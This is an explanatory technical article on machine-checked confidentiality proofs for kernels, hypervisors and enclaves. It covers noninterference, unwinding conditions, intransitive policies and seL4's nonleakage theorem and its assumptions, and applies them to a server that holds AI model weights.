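# Machine-checked confidentiality proofs for kernels, hypervisors and enclaves, and what they offer a server that holds AI model weights

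## What does a machine-checked confidentiality proof say?

A machine-checked confidentiality proof is a mathematical argument, with every step checked by a computer, that a piece of software keeps one program's secrets from another. Since 2013, several research groups have finished such proofs for small pieces of system software. These include kernels, the core part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs; hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer and keep them apart; and the software that manages enclaves, which are isolated programs whose memory the operating system cannot read. An error in this software can expose everything that runs above it, and the code is short enough that a complete proof is feasible, though it usually takes a lot of work.

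The weights of a large AI model, the numbers that training produces, are a natural candidate for this kind of protection because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's consent. A *weight server* is a machine that loads a model's weights, runs the model on GPUs (the processors that do its arithmetic) and returns its answers. The weights are stored encrypted. When the server starts, software reads them into the host's main memory and copies them from there into GPU memory. Setups differ in where the decryption happens, but the GPU has to compute with the weights, so they end up in its memory unencrypted, as *plaintext weights*. For each prompt from a client, the GPU computes an output from the prompt and the weights, and the host sends that output over the network.

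The owner wants the weights to influence what leaves the machine only through answers to prompts. But they could also leak in other ways, such as through a freed page of memory that still holds weights when another program receives it. Testing can find some of these leaks, but it covers a finite number of cases, and a thief needs only one that nobody tried. *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues' account of a proof about the kernel of that name, argues that formal verification can show the absence of whole classes of vulnerability. It adds that hypervisors, which many people had proposed as the remedy for insecure operating systems, turned out to have critical vulnerabilities too. With a proof, an outside evaluator can stop hunting for leaks in the verified code and check whether the proof's assumptions hold on the machine in question. The *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software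 that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

### Two runs that differ only in the secret

Most of these proofs establish some form of *noninterference*, a property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It concerns two runs of the same system that start alike and receive the same inputs, except that the secret differs. For example, a server might hold one set of weights in the first run and a different set in the second. The property holds if an observer whom the policy forbids to learn about the weights sees exactly the same thing in both runs, for every pair of secrets and every sequence of inputs. What the observer sees then carries no information about the secret, because it would have been the same with any other secret.

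The proof has to compare two runs because a log of one run, however complete, can't show whether the output depends on the weights. The log may contain digits that match part of a weight file by chance, or digits that look like noise but encode part of one. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, calls noninterference a typical example of a *hyperproperty*, a property of sets of runs, and notes that program verification has traditionally dealt with properties of single runs.

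A version on which much later work builds comes from Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. Rushby models a computer as a machine with states and actions. Each action moves the machine to a new state and returns an output. Each action also belongs to a *domain*, a unit whose secrets the policy protects, such as a process, partition, enclave or virtual machine. The policy is a list of which domains may inform which others. For an observing domain u and a sequence of actions α, the function purge(α, u) deletes from α every action of a domain that may not inform u. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a,

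output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

where s₀ is the initial state, run(s₀, α) is the state after the whole sequence, and dom(a) is the domain that performs a. Rushby describes the action a as an experiment. The observer performs it in order to learn something about what happened earlier, and security means that no such experiment can tell the full history from the purged one.

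Here the secret is what the other domain did, including whether it did anything. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that deleting a secret action is a somewhat different test from changing a secret value, because it protects the occurrence of events as well as data. The two tests are close when the secret enters through an action. If the observer's output after "load weights A" equals the output with the loading deleted, and the same holds for "load weights B", then A and B give equal outputs too. Proofs differ in which test they use, and the theorem about seL4 uses the one that changes a secret value.

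*Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a verification tool of the same name, gives a small example of a leak that the definition exposes. A system call named spawn creates a new thread and returns its identifier, and the kernel hands out identifiers in order. Two threads, T1 and T2, are not allowed to communicate. T2 calls spawn and gets 3, T1 calls spawn and gets 4, and T2 calls spawn again and gets 5. If we delete T1's call and replay the rest, T2 gets 3 and then 4. T2's second identifier changes from 5 to 4, so T2 can tell that T1 acted. If T1 spawns x threads between T2's two calls, T2 can work out x from the gap between its identifiers.

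Neither thread touched the other's memory, so neither would have broken a rule about who may read which file or page. Rushby makes roughly this complaint about definitions of security based on access control. They describe a mechanism, and a plainly insecure system can satisfy the letter of the rules. The classic model by Bell and La Padula did not include the reference monitor's own tables among the protected objects, so two of the rules in its published interpretation for the Multics operating system permitted leaks.

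A leak through stored state, such as a counter, a memory page or an error code, is a *storage channel*. A leak through how long something takes is a *timing channel*. The definition above covers timing channels only if the model's outputs include time, which they usually don't. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues exclude timing, sound and energy from their claims, and Murray and colleagues leave fine-grained timing to other techniques. Such a theorem covers every program an attacker could run, but it rules out only leaks through observations that the model includes.

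### Checking single steps

The definition covers all sequences of actions, of any length, so nobody can check them one by one. Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard solution, *unwinding conditions*, in a second paper. An unwinding condition is a check on single steps of a system, and a suitable set of them implies noninterference for whole runs.

For each domain u, the method needs a relation between states, under which two states are alike to u if u cannot tell them apart. Rushby's version has three conditions.

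- *Output consistency*: if two states are alike to the domain that is about to act, its action returns the same output in both.
- *Local respect*: an action by a domain that may not inform u leads to a state that is alike, to u, to the state before it.
- *Step consistency*: if two states are alike to u, then performing the same action in both leads to states that are again alike to u.

Comparing a run of the full history with a run of the purged history, both from the same initial state, shows why these conditions suffice. When an action is forbidden, only the full run takes a step, and local respect keeps the two states alike to u. Both runs take every permitted action, and step consistency keeps the states alike to u. When u performs its experiment at the end, output consistency ensures that the two outputs are equal.

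The spawn call fails these checks. Its output depends on the kernel's counter, so by output consistency two states with different counters cannot be alike to T2. But a call by T1 raises the counter, which breaks local respect, so no relation can pass both checks. Rushby proves that a suitable relation exists for every system that is secure under the definition above, so a system without one is not secure. The hard part of a proof is finding the relation and the *invariants*, facts that hold in every state the system can reach.

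Two kinds of software help with the checking. A *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq (now Rocq), checks each step of a proof that people or software have written. It can handle almost any mathematics, including induction over runs of unlimited length, but someone has to come up with the argument. An *SMT solver*, such as Z3, takes a logical formula and decides automatically whether any values make it true. To check an unwinding condition, the solver searches for a pair of states and an action that violate it. If it establishes that none exist, the condition holds.

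Nickel combines the two. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues proved once, in Coq, that their unwinding conditions imply noninterference for any system. Z3 then checks the conditions for each particular system, and if a check fails, it produces a counterexample with the operation, its arguments and the states involved. In the spawn case, a developer would see the leak. The work is divided this way because the logic that Nickel gives to Z3 cannot express "every reachable state", so developers supply an invariant that covers the reachable states and perhaps some others. A poor choice of invariant or relation can make the proof fail but cannot make a false theorem pass. However, the policy, Z3 and Nickel's own checking code all have to be correct. The automation also limits Nickel to deterministic systems on a single processor.

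Machine checking also makes it easier to test whether a result still holds when the definitions change, as Rushby noticed early. He had checked his main theorem with a verification system named EHDM. To find out whether the result depended on a small difference between his model and an earlier one, he edited the definitions and reran all the proofs.

### From the specification to the code

Reasoning about secrecy directly in a kernel's code is laborious because the code is so detailed, so proofs usually start from a specification, a shorter description of what each operation does. *Functional correctness* means that the code does what its specification says for all inputs. The usual way to prove it is by *refinement*, which shows that every behaviour of the code is one its specification allows. Murray and colleagues define this formally as requiring that, for every starting state and every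 sequence of transitions, the observable states the code can reach are a subset of those the specification can reach. One then proves noninterference for the specification and uses refinement to extend the result to the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that working on the specification reduced their effort by about an order of magnitude.

Functional correctness does not imply confidentiality. A kernel that hands out thread identifiers in order may implement its specification perfectly and still leak information, because the leak is in the specification. More surprisingly, even a secure specification can have an insecure refinement.

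*End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (Costanzo, Shao and Gu, 2016) illustrates this *refinement paradox* with two small programs. A secret bit x is either 0 or 1. Program P ignores x and prints a random bit, so its set of possible outputs is {0, 1} for either value of x, and an observer learns nothing about x. Program Q prints x, so its set of outputs is {0} when x is 0 and {1} when x is 1. Both sets are subsets of {0, 1}, which makes Q a valid refinement of P even though Q uses the secret to settle a choice that P left random. Refinement misses the leak because it compares the code with the specification for one value of the secret at a time, while secrecy depends on a comparison across values.

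The usual solution is to forbid specifications like P. Costanzo and colleagues use an unwinding condition, which requires that if two states look the same to the observer, any step from one and any step from the other must lead to states that also look the same. The two starting states can be the same state, so the condition also forbids a step from having two possible outcomes that the observer could tell apart. P has such a step, so it fails the condition although it leaks nothing. The seL4 proof avoids the paradox in the same way, and Costanzo and colleagues take the success of both projects as reasonable evidence that the restriction does little harm in practice.

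A weight server would quickly run into this restriction, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A specification that permitted "some likely word" would allow an implementation that encodes the weights in its choice of words. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues list ways to remove such freedom, including making the choice an explicit input and writing the exact algorithm into the specification. For a language model, the first option could mean treating the random numbers as an input that does not depend on the weights. The server would then have only one correct answer for any given combination of random numbers, prompt and weights.

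Even with a deterministic specification, refinement can fail to preserve confidentiality. Costanzo and colleagues also describe a specification that swaps two secret variables, x and y, and leaves a public variable z unchanged. The code uses z as scratch space, copying x into z, y into x, and z into y. If the proof relates code to specification by comparing only x and y, it succeeds even though z now holds a secret. They therefore require the relation between the two levels to preserve what each observer can and cannot distinguish. Barthe notes more generally that the classic notion of refinement used to prove compilers correct does not preserve security properties. A paper's claim that a security result "carries down to the code" therefore depends on which notion of refinement it uses.

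### Policies with an intermediary

For a weight server, plain noninterference is the wrong property. Let W be the domain that holds the weights, I the inference program and C the client. A policy that forbids W to inform C makes the server useless, because under the definition above no answer may depend on the weights at all. A policy that permits W to inform C also allows the server to send the weight file. The owner wants a policy between these two, in which W may inform I and I may inform C, but W may not inform C directly. A release of secret information that the policy permits is a *declassification*, and practical systems can rarely do without one. *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) states that without such releases "there is no way to get results out of these systems".

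A policy is transitive if, whenever A may inform B and B may inform C, A may also inform C. Military classification levels work like this, and Rushby proves that transitive policies are exactly the policies of that type. *Intransitive noninterference* is the form for policies in which A may inform B and B may inform C, but A may not inform C directly. Rushby's motivating case was an encryption device. It receives plaintext messages on its "red" side, sends their bodies through an encryption unit and their headers through a bypass, and outputs the results on its "black" side. Red must influence black for messages to get through, but only through those two components.

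Finding the right definition took a decade. In their original paper, Goguen and Meseguer suggested expressing such policies by leaving out the direct permission, which does not work for the reason just given. They recognised the problem, and in 1984 proposed what Mullins describes as conditional noninterference, under which a high-level domain may affect a low-level one only through a dedicated channel. Rushby credits the first really satisfactory treatment to Haigh and Young at Honeywell, in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987) and a version they had published the year before. They realised that whether W's action may affect C depends on what happens afterwards, in particular on whether I acts in between. Rushby kept this definition and made it precise, but replaced the accompanying unwinding theorem, which he argued was probably either false or of very narrow use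 because a crucial condition in it had no exact definition.

The precise form rests on a function called *sources*. For a sequence of actions and an observer u, it computes the set of domains that may have influenced u by the end. One works backwards from the last action:

- With no actions left, the set is {u}.
- For each earlier action, add its domain if that domain may inform some domain already in the set.

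The purged sequence then keeps only those actions whose domain belongs to the sources computed from that action to the end. As before, the observer's output must be the same after the full sequence and after the purged one.

Suppose W has an action *load*, which puts the weights into a buffer, and I has an action *infer*, which computes an answer and puts it into an outbox. The set starts as {C}, and we go through the actions backwards. If *load* runs and then *infer*, we reach *infer* first. It belongs to I, which may inform C, so I joins the set. *Load* belongs to W, which may inform I, so W joins too. If *infer* runs and then *load*, we reach *load* while the set is still {C}. W may not inform C, so W stays out. The earlier *infer* then adds I.

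| Order of actions | Sources of C | What the purge deletes |
|---|---|---|
| *load*, *infer* | {C, I, W} | nothing |
| *infer*, *load* | {C, I} | *load* |
| *infer*, *load*, *infer* | {C, I, W} | nothing |

In the middle row, the definition requires the client's view after *infer* and *load* to equal its view after *infer* alone, so loading new weights must have no visible effect on the client until the inference program next runs. A real server must also let C inform I, since prompts come from the client, but adding that permission changes none of the three results.

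Step consistency is the only unwinding condition that changes; output consistency and local respect stay the same. Ordinary step consistency requires that what u sees after an action depend only on what u saw before. This fails for C, because the new content of the outbox depends on a buffer that C cannot see. Rushby weakens the condition so that what u sees after an action may also depend on what the acting domain could see.

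We can now prove the little server secure. Suppose C sees only the outbox, I sees only the buffer, W sees neither, and C has an action *read* that returns the content of the outbox. The output of *read* depends only on what C sees, so output consistency holds. *Load* does not change the outbox, *infer* cannot change what W sees because W sees nothing, and *read* changes nothing, so local respect holds. After *infer*, the outbox depends only on the buffer and the prompt, and I sees the buffer, so weak step consistency holds. If *read* returned the buffer instead, the server would be insecure. After *load* and then *read*, with no action by I in between, the client would receive the weights, while in the purged run it would receive nothing.

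Rushby's definition has critics. Van der Meyden argues that Haigh and Young's definition allows information flows that conflict with the intuition behind it, and *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) extends the criticism to later work that builds on Rushby's version. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues considered stricter definitions for Nickel but kept the older kind, which was simpler and sufficient for their systems. A stricter rule about intermediaries would not solve the more pressing difficulty for a weight server.

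### The route, and what travels along it

The short proof above does not depend on what *infer* computes. Suppose the inference program ignores the prompt and copies the whole buffer, including the weights, into the outbox. C's *read* still depends only on the outbox, *load* still does not change the outbox, and the outbox's new content still depends only on what was visible to I. Every condition holds, so the system satisfies the policy even though the client has the weights. The theorem restricts the route by which the weights may influence the client, but not how much of them takes that route or in what form.

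These limits are deliberate. Rushby writes in a footnote about the components that carry traffic in the encryption device, "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues likewise call the correctness of a program that declassifies a user's data an orthogonal problem. The theorem still greatly reduces the code that needs scrutiny, because when its assumptions hold, only the inference program could leak the weights, rather than any program on the machine.

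The definition counts a flow as "by way of I" whenever I acts between *load* and *read*, even if I did not ask for the data to be sent. Once *infer* has run after *load*, the purge deletes nothing, and the definition compares a run with itself. This is the normal condition on a server that answers prompts all day. If the kernel copied the buffer to the client of its own accord while carrying out a routine request by the inference program, the definition would still be satisfied. The relation used in the unwinding proof gives more detail, because it records what each domain can see. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues discuss a variant called noninfluence, which makes this relation part of the claim, so that a reader can check which part of the system's state a given flow involves. The reader then has more things to trust.

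Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by *what* information a system releases, *who* releases it, *where* in the system the release happens and *when*. Intransitive noninterference belongs under "where". Mantel and Reinhard (2007) observe that each approach mainly addresses one of these questions and does not adequately control the others.

A policy about "what" would catch the copying program. It would require that the client see the same thing in any two runs that use different weights but give the same answer to the client's prompt. An inference program that sends the client only the answer passes. The copying program fails, because the client sees two different weight files. But this policy applies to the inference program itself, including any part that runs on the GPU, and a theorem about the kernel underneath does not show that the program satisfies it.

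It would also leave open how much information may be released. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. If the policy doesn't specify which four, an attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number. The client of a weight server chooses the prompts and can send a great many. Sabelfeld and Sands also show that if a policy permits the release of a function that gives a different result for every secret, it also accepts a program that prints the secret itself, because two runs that agree on the function's result must also agree on the secret. If the answers a client may collect are ever enough to determine the weights, a policy that permits all those answers also permits the release of the weights.

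## What was proved about the seL4 kernel?

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that keeps only a few mechanisms for itself, such as threads, memory protection, messages and interrupts, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers finished a proof of functional correctness for its C code. The 2013 paper by Murray and colleagues added confidentiality. To their knowledge, it was the first complete machine-checked proof of this kind for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. The closest predecessor, for a commercial kernel called INTEGRITY-178B, concerned a detailed model that people had written by hand, and only an informal argument connected that model to the code.

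The proof assumes that after start-up every program on the machine is malicious, that all of them work together, and that they know the kernel's code and the configuration. They can run any instructions and make any kernel call. The policy separates *partitions*, which are the domains in this theorem. A partition consists of programs, their memory and the kernel data that serves them, and it can be as large as a Linux system with all its applications. The theorem shows that programs in one partition cannot use the kernel's stored state to learn what another partition holds, unless the policy permits it.

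### From capabilities to a policy

seL4 controls access with *capabilities*. A capability combines a reference to one kernel object, such as a thread or a page of memory, with a set of access rights. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own tables, and a program can only name a place in such a table. If a program makes up an address with no capability behind it, the kernel rejects the call, so programs can't forge capabilities. A program that wants to stop a thread or read its registers needs a capability to that thread.

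At start-up a single initial thread has complete authority. It creates the partitions, gives each one its capabilities, sets up the channels between them and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from then on.

Murray and colleagues summarise the distribution of capabilities in an access-control policy. They label every kernel object and memory location with a *subject*, using one subject for each partition. They then draw a graph in which each arrow between subjects stands for a kind of authority, such as Read, Write or the right to send a message. The graph must include all the authority in the system and may include more. No subject may have the authority to pass capabilities to another, because authority could then grow beyond what the graph shows.

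This graph describes who may access what, which is not enough for confidentiality, as the thread identifier example showed. Murray and colleagues therefore use it to derive a second policy, which describes who may inform whom. They first compute the *extent* of each partition, which is the set of subjects it can learn about directly. A partition can learn about a subject by reading its memory, or because the kernel reads the subject's state during a system call and reveals it in the result. Partition A may then inform partition B if A's subject can change anything in B's extent.

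We can apply these rules to the earlier small weight server, with the weights in W, the inference program in I and the client in C. Suppose I has read-only access to the page where W keeps the weights, and C has read-only access to the page where I puts its answers.

| Partition | Extent | Who else may inform it |
|---|---|---|
| W | W | nobody |
| I | I, W | W |
| C | C, I | I |

W can change its own memory, which belongs to I's extent, so information may flow from W to I. Information may flow from I to C for the same reason. But W can't change anything in I or C, so information may not flow directly from W to C. This policy, with I as the intermediary, is the one a weight server needs, and it follows from the capabilities.

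The labels are coarse, though, so C's extent contains all of I, including any weights that I has copied, and not just the page with the answers. C can't read I's other pages directly, because it has no capability to them, but the theorem no longer rules out subtler leaks from I to C. A designer could fix this by adding a small partition that copies finished answers from I into a page that C can read. C's extent would then contain only C and the new partition.

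### A scheduler that nobody may inform

The kernel also decides which partition runs next, which can leak information between partitions. If a partition gets more processor time when its neighbour is idle, it can infer how busy the neighbour is. seL4's original scheduler chose threads by priority and did not isolate partitions. Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that runs the partitions in a fixed order, each for a fixed length of time, and uses priorities only among the threads inside a partition. The drawback is that the processor sits idle when a partition has nothing to do in its slice.

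The information-flow policy treats the scheduler as a separate partition, called PSched. Information may flow from PSched to every other partition, because the scheduler decides when they run, but not from any of them to PSched. Otherwise, information could flow between any two partitions through the scheduler, and the policy would forbid very little.

For years, developers had to compile the schedule into the kernel. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) proposed that a program with a special capability could set schedules and switch between them at run time. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists this feature among that version's changes. The existing proof already assumed that the capability no longer exists, so it still applies to systems where that is true. Klein and colleagues also considered moving the scheduler out of the kernel,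 but this would have invalidated the information-flow theorems, and they wrote that isolation "would no longer be a property of seL4."

### What nonleakage hides

The fixed schedule also affects which form of noninterference makes sense. Rushby's definition depends on deleting the actions of forbidden domains. In the seL4 model, one action of a partition is everything it does between two timer ticks, so deleting an action leaves the scheduler a tick behind. Ordinary partitions are not allowed to pass information to the scheduler, so Rushby's definition would count this as a leak, even though the schedule fixed the number of ticks in advance.

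Murray and colleagues therefore use *nonleakage*, a property that they adapted from work by von Oheimb. It compares two runs with the same number of steps but different contents. Let alike(p, s, t) mean that everything in the extent of partition p is the same in states s and t. For the scheduler it means that the same partition is running in both states with the same number of ticks left. Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that may inform p, directly or through others, when the system takes n steps from s. The idea is Rushby's, but the set depends on the state because the kernel has to look up which partition is running. Nonleakage requires that

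if alike(PSched, s, t), and alike(q, s, t) for every q in sources(n, s, p), then alike(p, s′, t′)

for all reachable states s and t, every n and p, and all states s′ and t′ that the system can reach from s and t in n steps.

For example, suppose s and t differ only in the weights that W holds, and W and C take turns for a thousand ticks while I never runs. The only source of C is C itself, so C must see the same thing in both runs. If I runs during that time, it also becomes a source of C. Because the weights are in I's extent, alike(I, s, t) is false, so nonleakage, like Rushby's definition, does not restrict what C sees.

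A partition can still learn that the others exist, what the schedule is, how much time has passed and, when its own slice begins, that the previous partition's slice has ended. But it can't learn what the previous partition did during that slice, because in the model a partition's system calls and computations are part of its contents, which nonleakage protects. A client could therefore learn that W had run, but not whether W had loaded new weights or done nothing.

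The model treats everything between two ticks as one step because of how it represents interrupt checks. During long system calls, the kernel checks for waiting interrupts at certain points. Each check advances a counter in the model, and the number of checks depends on the data the call is working on. If every call were a separate step, other partitions could learn something about that data from the counter. In reality no other partition runs until the next tick, and the larger steps reflect this. However, the model leaves out a real delay. The kernel does not respond to interrupts during a call except at those points, so a partition can delay the next one by making a call just before its slice ends. The next partition could measure this delay, which makes it a timing channel outside the theorem.

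### The four premises

The theorem is conditional on the state of the system after the initial thread has finished its work. Simplified a little, it has four premises:

- The kernel's invariants hold.
- The access-control policy covers all the authority that exists, and it is well formed for every subject.
- All interrupts except the timer's are off.
- A permanent spare copy exists of every capability that refers to something in another partition.

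The last two conditions look odd, but the proof failed without them. An evaluator needs to check all four only once, after set-up, because Murray and colleagues showed that a running system preserves them.

### The proof of a single step

Murray and colleagues prove nonleakage with an unwinding condition. Let r be the partition that is running in state s. The condition is

if alike(p, s, t) and alike(PSched, s, t), and also alike(r, s, t) in case r may inform p, then alike(p, s′, t′)

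where s′ and t′ are now any states one step after s and t. What p sees after a step may depend on what p saw before, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if the policy allows it, but on nothing else. An earlier result shows that this condition is equivalent to nonleakage, so the proof loses nothing by using it.

When r may not inform p, and p is an ordinary partition, most of the argument comes from a 2011 proof of *integrity*. Integrity means roughly that the running thread's capabilities authorise every change to the system's state, and that in suitable configurations no thread's authority grows. Under the information policy, r may inform p whenever r can change something in p's extent. So if r may not inform p, r can't change anything there, and what p can observe is the same before and after the step. This holds for the steps from both s and t, so if s and t looked the same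 to p, the resulting states do too.

If p is the scheduler, little can go wrong, because the only part of its state that changes while another partition runs is its position in the sequence of timer interrupts. The step always moves that position to the next tick.

Most of the effort went into the case in which r may inform p. The proof has to show that when the kernel acts for the running partition, it reads only state that it may reveal to that partition. This was fairly straightforward for most system calls, and Murray and colleagues automated a good part of it. Calls that send something to another partition were harder. When a program sends a notification, for example, the kernel has to check whether a thread is waiting at the receiving endpoint, but the endpoint belongs to the other partition, and the sender must not find out. The proof goes through every state the endpoint could be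 in and shows that the sender observes the same result each time. Murray and colleagues count these proofs among the most challenging of the project.

The proof also covers what happens when the scheduler switches from one partition to the next. In the ARM version of seL4, all threads share a page of memory, which the kernel fills with information for whichever thread is running. If the kernel failed to overwrite the old contents, the next partition could read them. The same applies to the processor's registers. A leak through the registers would be serious on a weight server, because pieces of the weights pass through them when the processor copies weights from one buffer to another. The proof shows that nothing of the old partition remains in the shared page or the registers, as far as the formal model describes them.

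### Down to the C code

The nonleakage theorem holds for the 4,970-line specification and also for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The functional correctness proof had shown that the C code refines the specification, and refinement preserves nonleakage.

To avoid the refinement paradox, Murray and colleagues had to remove from the specification every choice that a program could observe. During the proof, they found several choices that the specification left open but the C code settled using data in kernel memory that the specification didn't mention. That data could have been secret, so each choice was a potential storage channel. They wrote the actual behaviour into the specification and proved functional correctness and integrity again for the new version. They left a few choices open, such as which hardware identifier an address space receives, and proved that the kernel never reveals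 them to programs.

The theorem therefore also covers kernel data too detailed to appear in the specification. If such data affected what a program sees, the specification would have to contain an observable choice, and the proof would have failed. But this argument works only for state that the kernel reads. Murray and colleagues give the example of porting the kernel to a processor with extra registers that it ignores. If the kernel doesn't clear those registers when it switches partitions, one partition can leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still go through. Finding such a leak requires comparing the hardware model with the real processor.

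### Channels that the proof exposed

The first surprise was that deleting a capability in seL4 can reveal something about another partition. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted. If two partitions have capabilities to the same endpoint and one deletes its copy, what the kernel does next depends on whether the other still has one. Murray and colleagues write that nobody had explicitly considered this before, although some people had worked with the kernel for years.

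The researchers restricted the configuration instead of changing how deletion works, and this restriction is the fourth premise. During set-up, the initial thread copies every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a table that no partition can access. Nobody can delete those copies, so no partition ever holds the last copy of such a capability. Partitions therefore can't close a channel between them once the system is running, because closing a one-way channel would send a signal in both directions.

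The kernel also does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Murray and colleagues again left the code unchanged and required that all interrupts except the timer's be off. A device driver then has to *poll*, or repeatedly check its device for new events. They note that this is common practice in separation kernels, which isolate partitions and permit only configured communication.

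Synchronous messages were known from the start to leak information back to the sender, which waits until the receiver is ready and so learns something about the receiver. The rules for deriving the information policy therefore treat any synchronous connection as a two-way flow. A designer who wants a one-way flow has to use notifications, for which the sender never waits, or shared memory that the receiver can only read. Murray and colleagues still had to prove that synchronous messages don't leak anything to third parties.

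Apart from the new scheduler and one minor edit to simplify the verification, the C code did not change. The channels through deletion and interrupts therefore still exist in the kernel, and the theorem covers only systems that avoid them. If an operator enables interrupts for a network card, the kernel still runs the same verified code, but the confidentiality theorem no longer applies.

### What the theorem assumes

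Besides its premises about configuration, the proof depends on the hardware and on code that it doesn't cover. Some of these assumptions have since been proved for certain processors. The main source for the current assumptions is *What the Proofs Assume*, by the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel.

- *Initial setup.* The initial thread has to distribute the capabilities as the policy describes. On 32-bit Arm, there is now also a proof of the program that does this, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
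- *Compiler and linker.* The 2013 proof assumed that they translate the C code correctly. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, an automatic tool now checks the finished binary against the meaning of the C code, provided that developers use the right compiler settings. The compiler and linker then no longer belong to the trusted computing base.
- *Assembly code.* Entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware need assembly. The 2013 version had 450 lines of it, and the Foundation now gives about 340 for Arm. Reviewers have read this code closely, but the proofs don't cover it.
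- *Boot code.* About 1,200 lines run before the kernel reaches its initial state. The developers once proved an earlier version correct down to a detailed specification, but the current proofs assume that the code works.
- *Hardware.* The processor has to behave as the model predicts, nobody may tamper with it, and the kernel has to manage its caches correctly. Murray and colleagues assumed a physically secured machine.
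- *One processor.* The 2013 theorem is about a machine with a single processor. seL4 can run on several, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes only a preliminary idea for proving a multicore version.
- *No DMA.* Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that no device does this. The Foundation now also allows DMA devices that don't misbehave, but says that their drivers must then be formally verified for the proof to carry over.
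- *No other sources of information.* Programs can read only registers and the memory pages available to them, and they can't use an external device to communicate.

Murray and colleagues called the ban on DMA the strongest restriction, and hoped that an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, might one day allow the ban to be relaxed. The ban is severe for a weight server because GPUs normally receive their data by DMA. The last assumption also matters if partitions share a GPU, since one partition might leave data on it that another can read.

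The Foundation acknowledges two further weaknesses. The kernel itself uses virtual memory, so the developers had to work out which conditions keep its memory accesses well behaved. The proof shows that the kernel meets those conditions, but nothing checks that the list is complete. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can travel, and the Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." Timing channels are the main omission. *Time Protection*, by the research group Trustworthy Systems, describes work on extending the proof to cover them.

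The main theorems rely on Isabelle/HOL, in which a small core checks every step. The check of the binary combines Isabelle/HOL and another proof assistant, HOL4, with two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the Foundation says do not give the same level of assurance. The binary check is still a big improvement on trusting a compiler. On the platforms that have it, the proofs connect the confidentiality policy to the instructions that the processor executes, except for the assembly and boot code.

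### 64-bit Arm and virtual machines

The 2013 proof was for 32-bit Arm processors, and a version for 64-bit RISC-V followed. In the second half of 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. Its announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, doesn't name a configuration, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only one for AArch64, with hypervisor mode and floating-point support switched on.

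Hypervisor mode would make a weight server much easier to build. In 2013, Linux had to be specially modified to run inside a partition. With hardware support for virtual machines, a partition can run ordinary Linux, which most GPU software expects.

It also makes the proof harder, as Barry (2026) of Proofcraft explained in a talk at that year's seL4 conference. The security proofs had to deal with two new kinds of kernel object. The virtual CPU holds the processor state of a guest operating system, and the other kind holds a thread's floating-point registers. Most kernel objects stay in memory, and the policy's labels determine which partition they belong to. The contents of these two move into physical registers and may remain there after the kernel has switched to another thread. A register could then hold one partition's data while another partition is running, so the proof can't permanently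 assign the register to either. Barry says this required new proof techniques.

The kernel might leave a thread's old values in the floating-point registers until another thread needs the registers, because saving and restoring them takes time and many threads never use floating point. The seL4 Foundation's design proposal *FPU Context Switching* gives the registers a current owner to track whose values they hold. The design also has to handle times when there is no owner, such as the start of a partition's slice before any of its threads has used floating point. Waiting also creates a timing channel, because a thread's first floating-point instruction takes longer if the kernel has to save another thread's values first, and the thread can measure the delay. In *Pre-RFC*, a discussion on the developers' forum, one participant suggests closing this channel by always saving and restoring the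 registers when the kernel switches partitions.

The new proof still assumes that the low-level code that switches between contexts is correct. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reported a fault in this code that leaked the register PAR_EL1 in hypervisor mode, including in verified Arm configurations. The fault is similar to the leftover register that Murray and colleagues warned about in 2013. The Foundation rated its severity as medium and described the damage as one thread overwriting another's value in that register.

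The table shows what the proofs cover on the main processor types. It leaves out variants for real-time systems, which have no confidentiality proof.

| Configuration | Hypervisor mode | Confidentiality proved | Proofs extend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | off | yes | binary |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor | on | no | C code |
| 64-bit Arm | on | yes | C code |
| 64-bit RISC-V | off | yes | binary |
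| 64-bit x86 | off | no | C code |

The 64-bit Arm configuration is the only one with both hypervisor mode and a confidentiality proof, but its proofs stop at the C code, so users still have to trust the compiler. The confidentiality proof covers the kernel's virtual CPUs but not the virtual machine monitor, the program that manages a guest. The monitor runs above the kernel like any other program, and the theorem assumes that such programs may be malicious. No verified configuration covers the IOMMU, debugging and profiling interfaces, or start-up. The 2026 conference programme mentions work on a clean model for IOMMU support.

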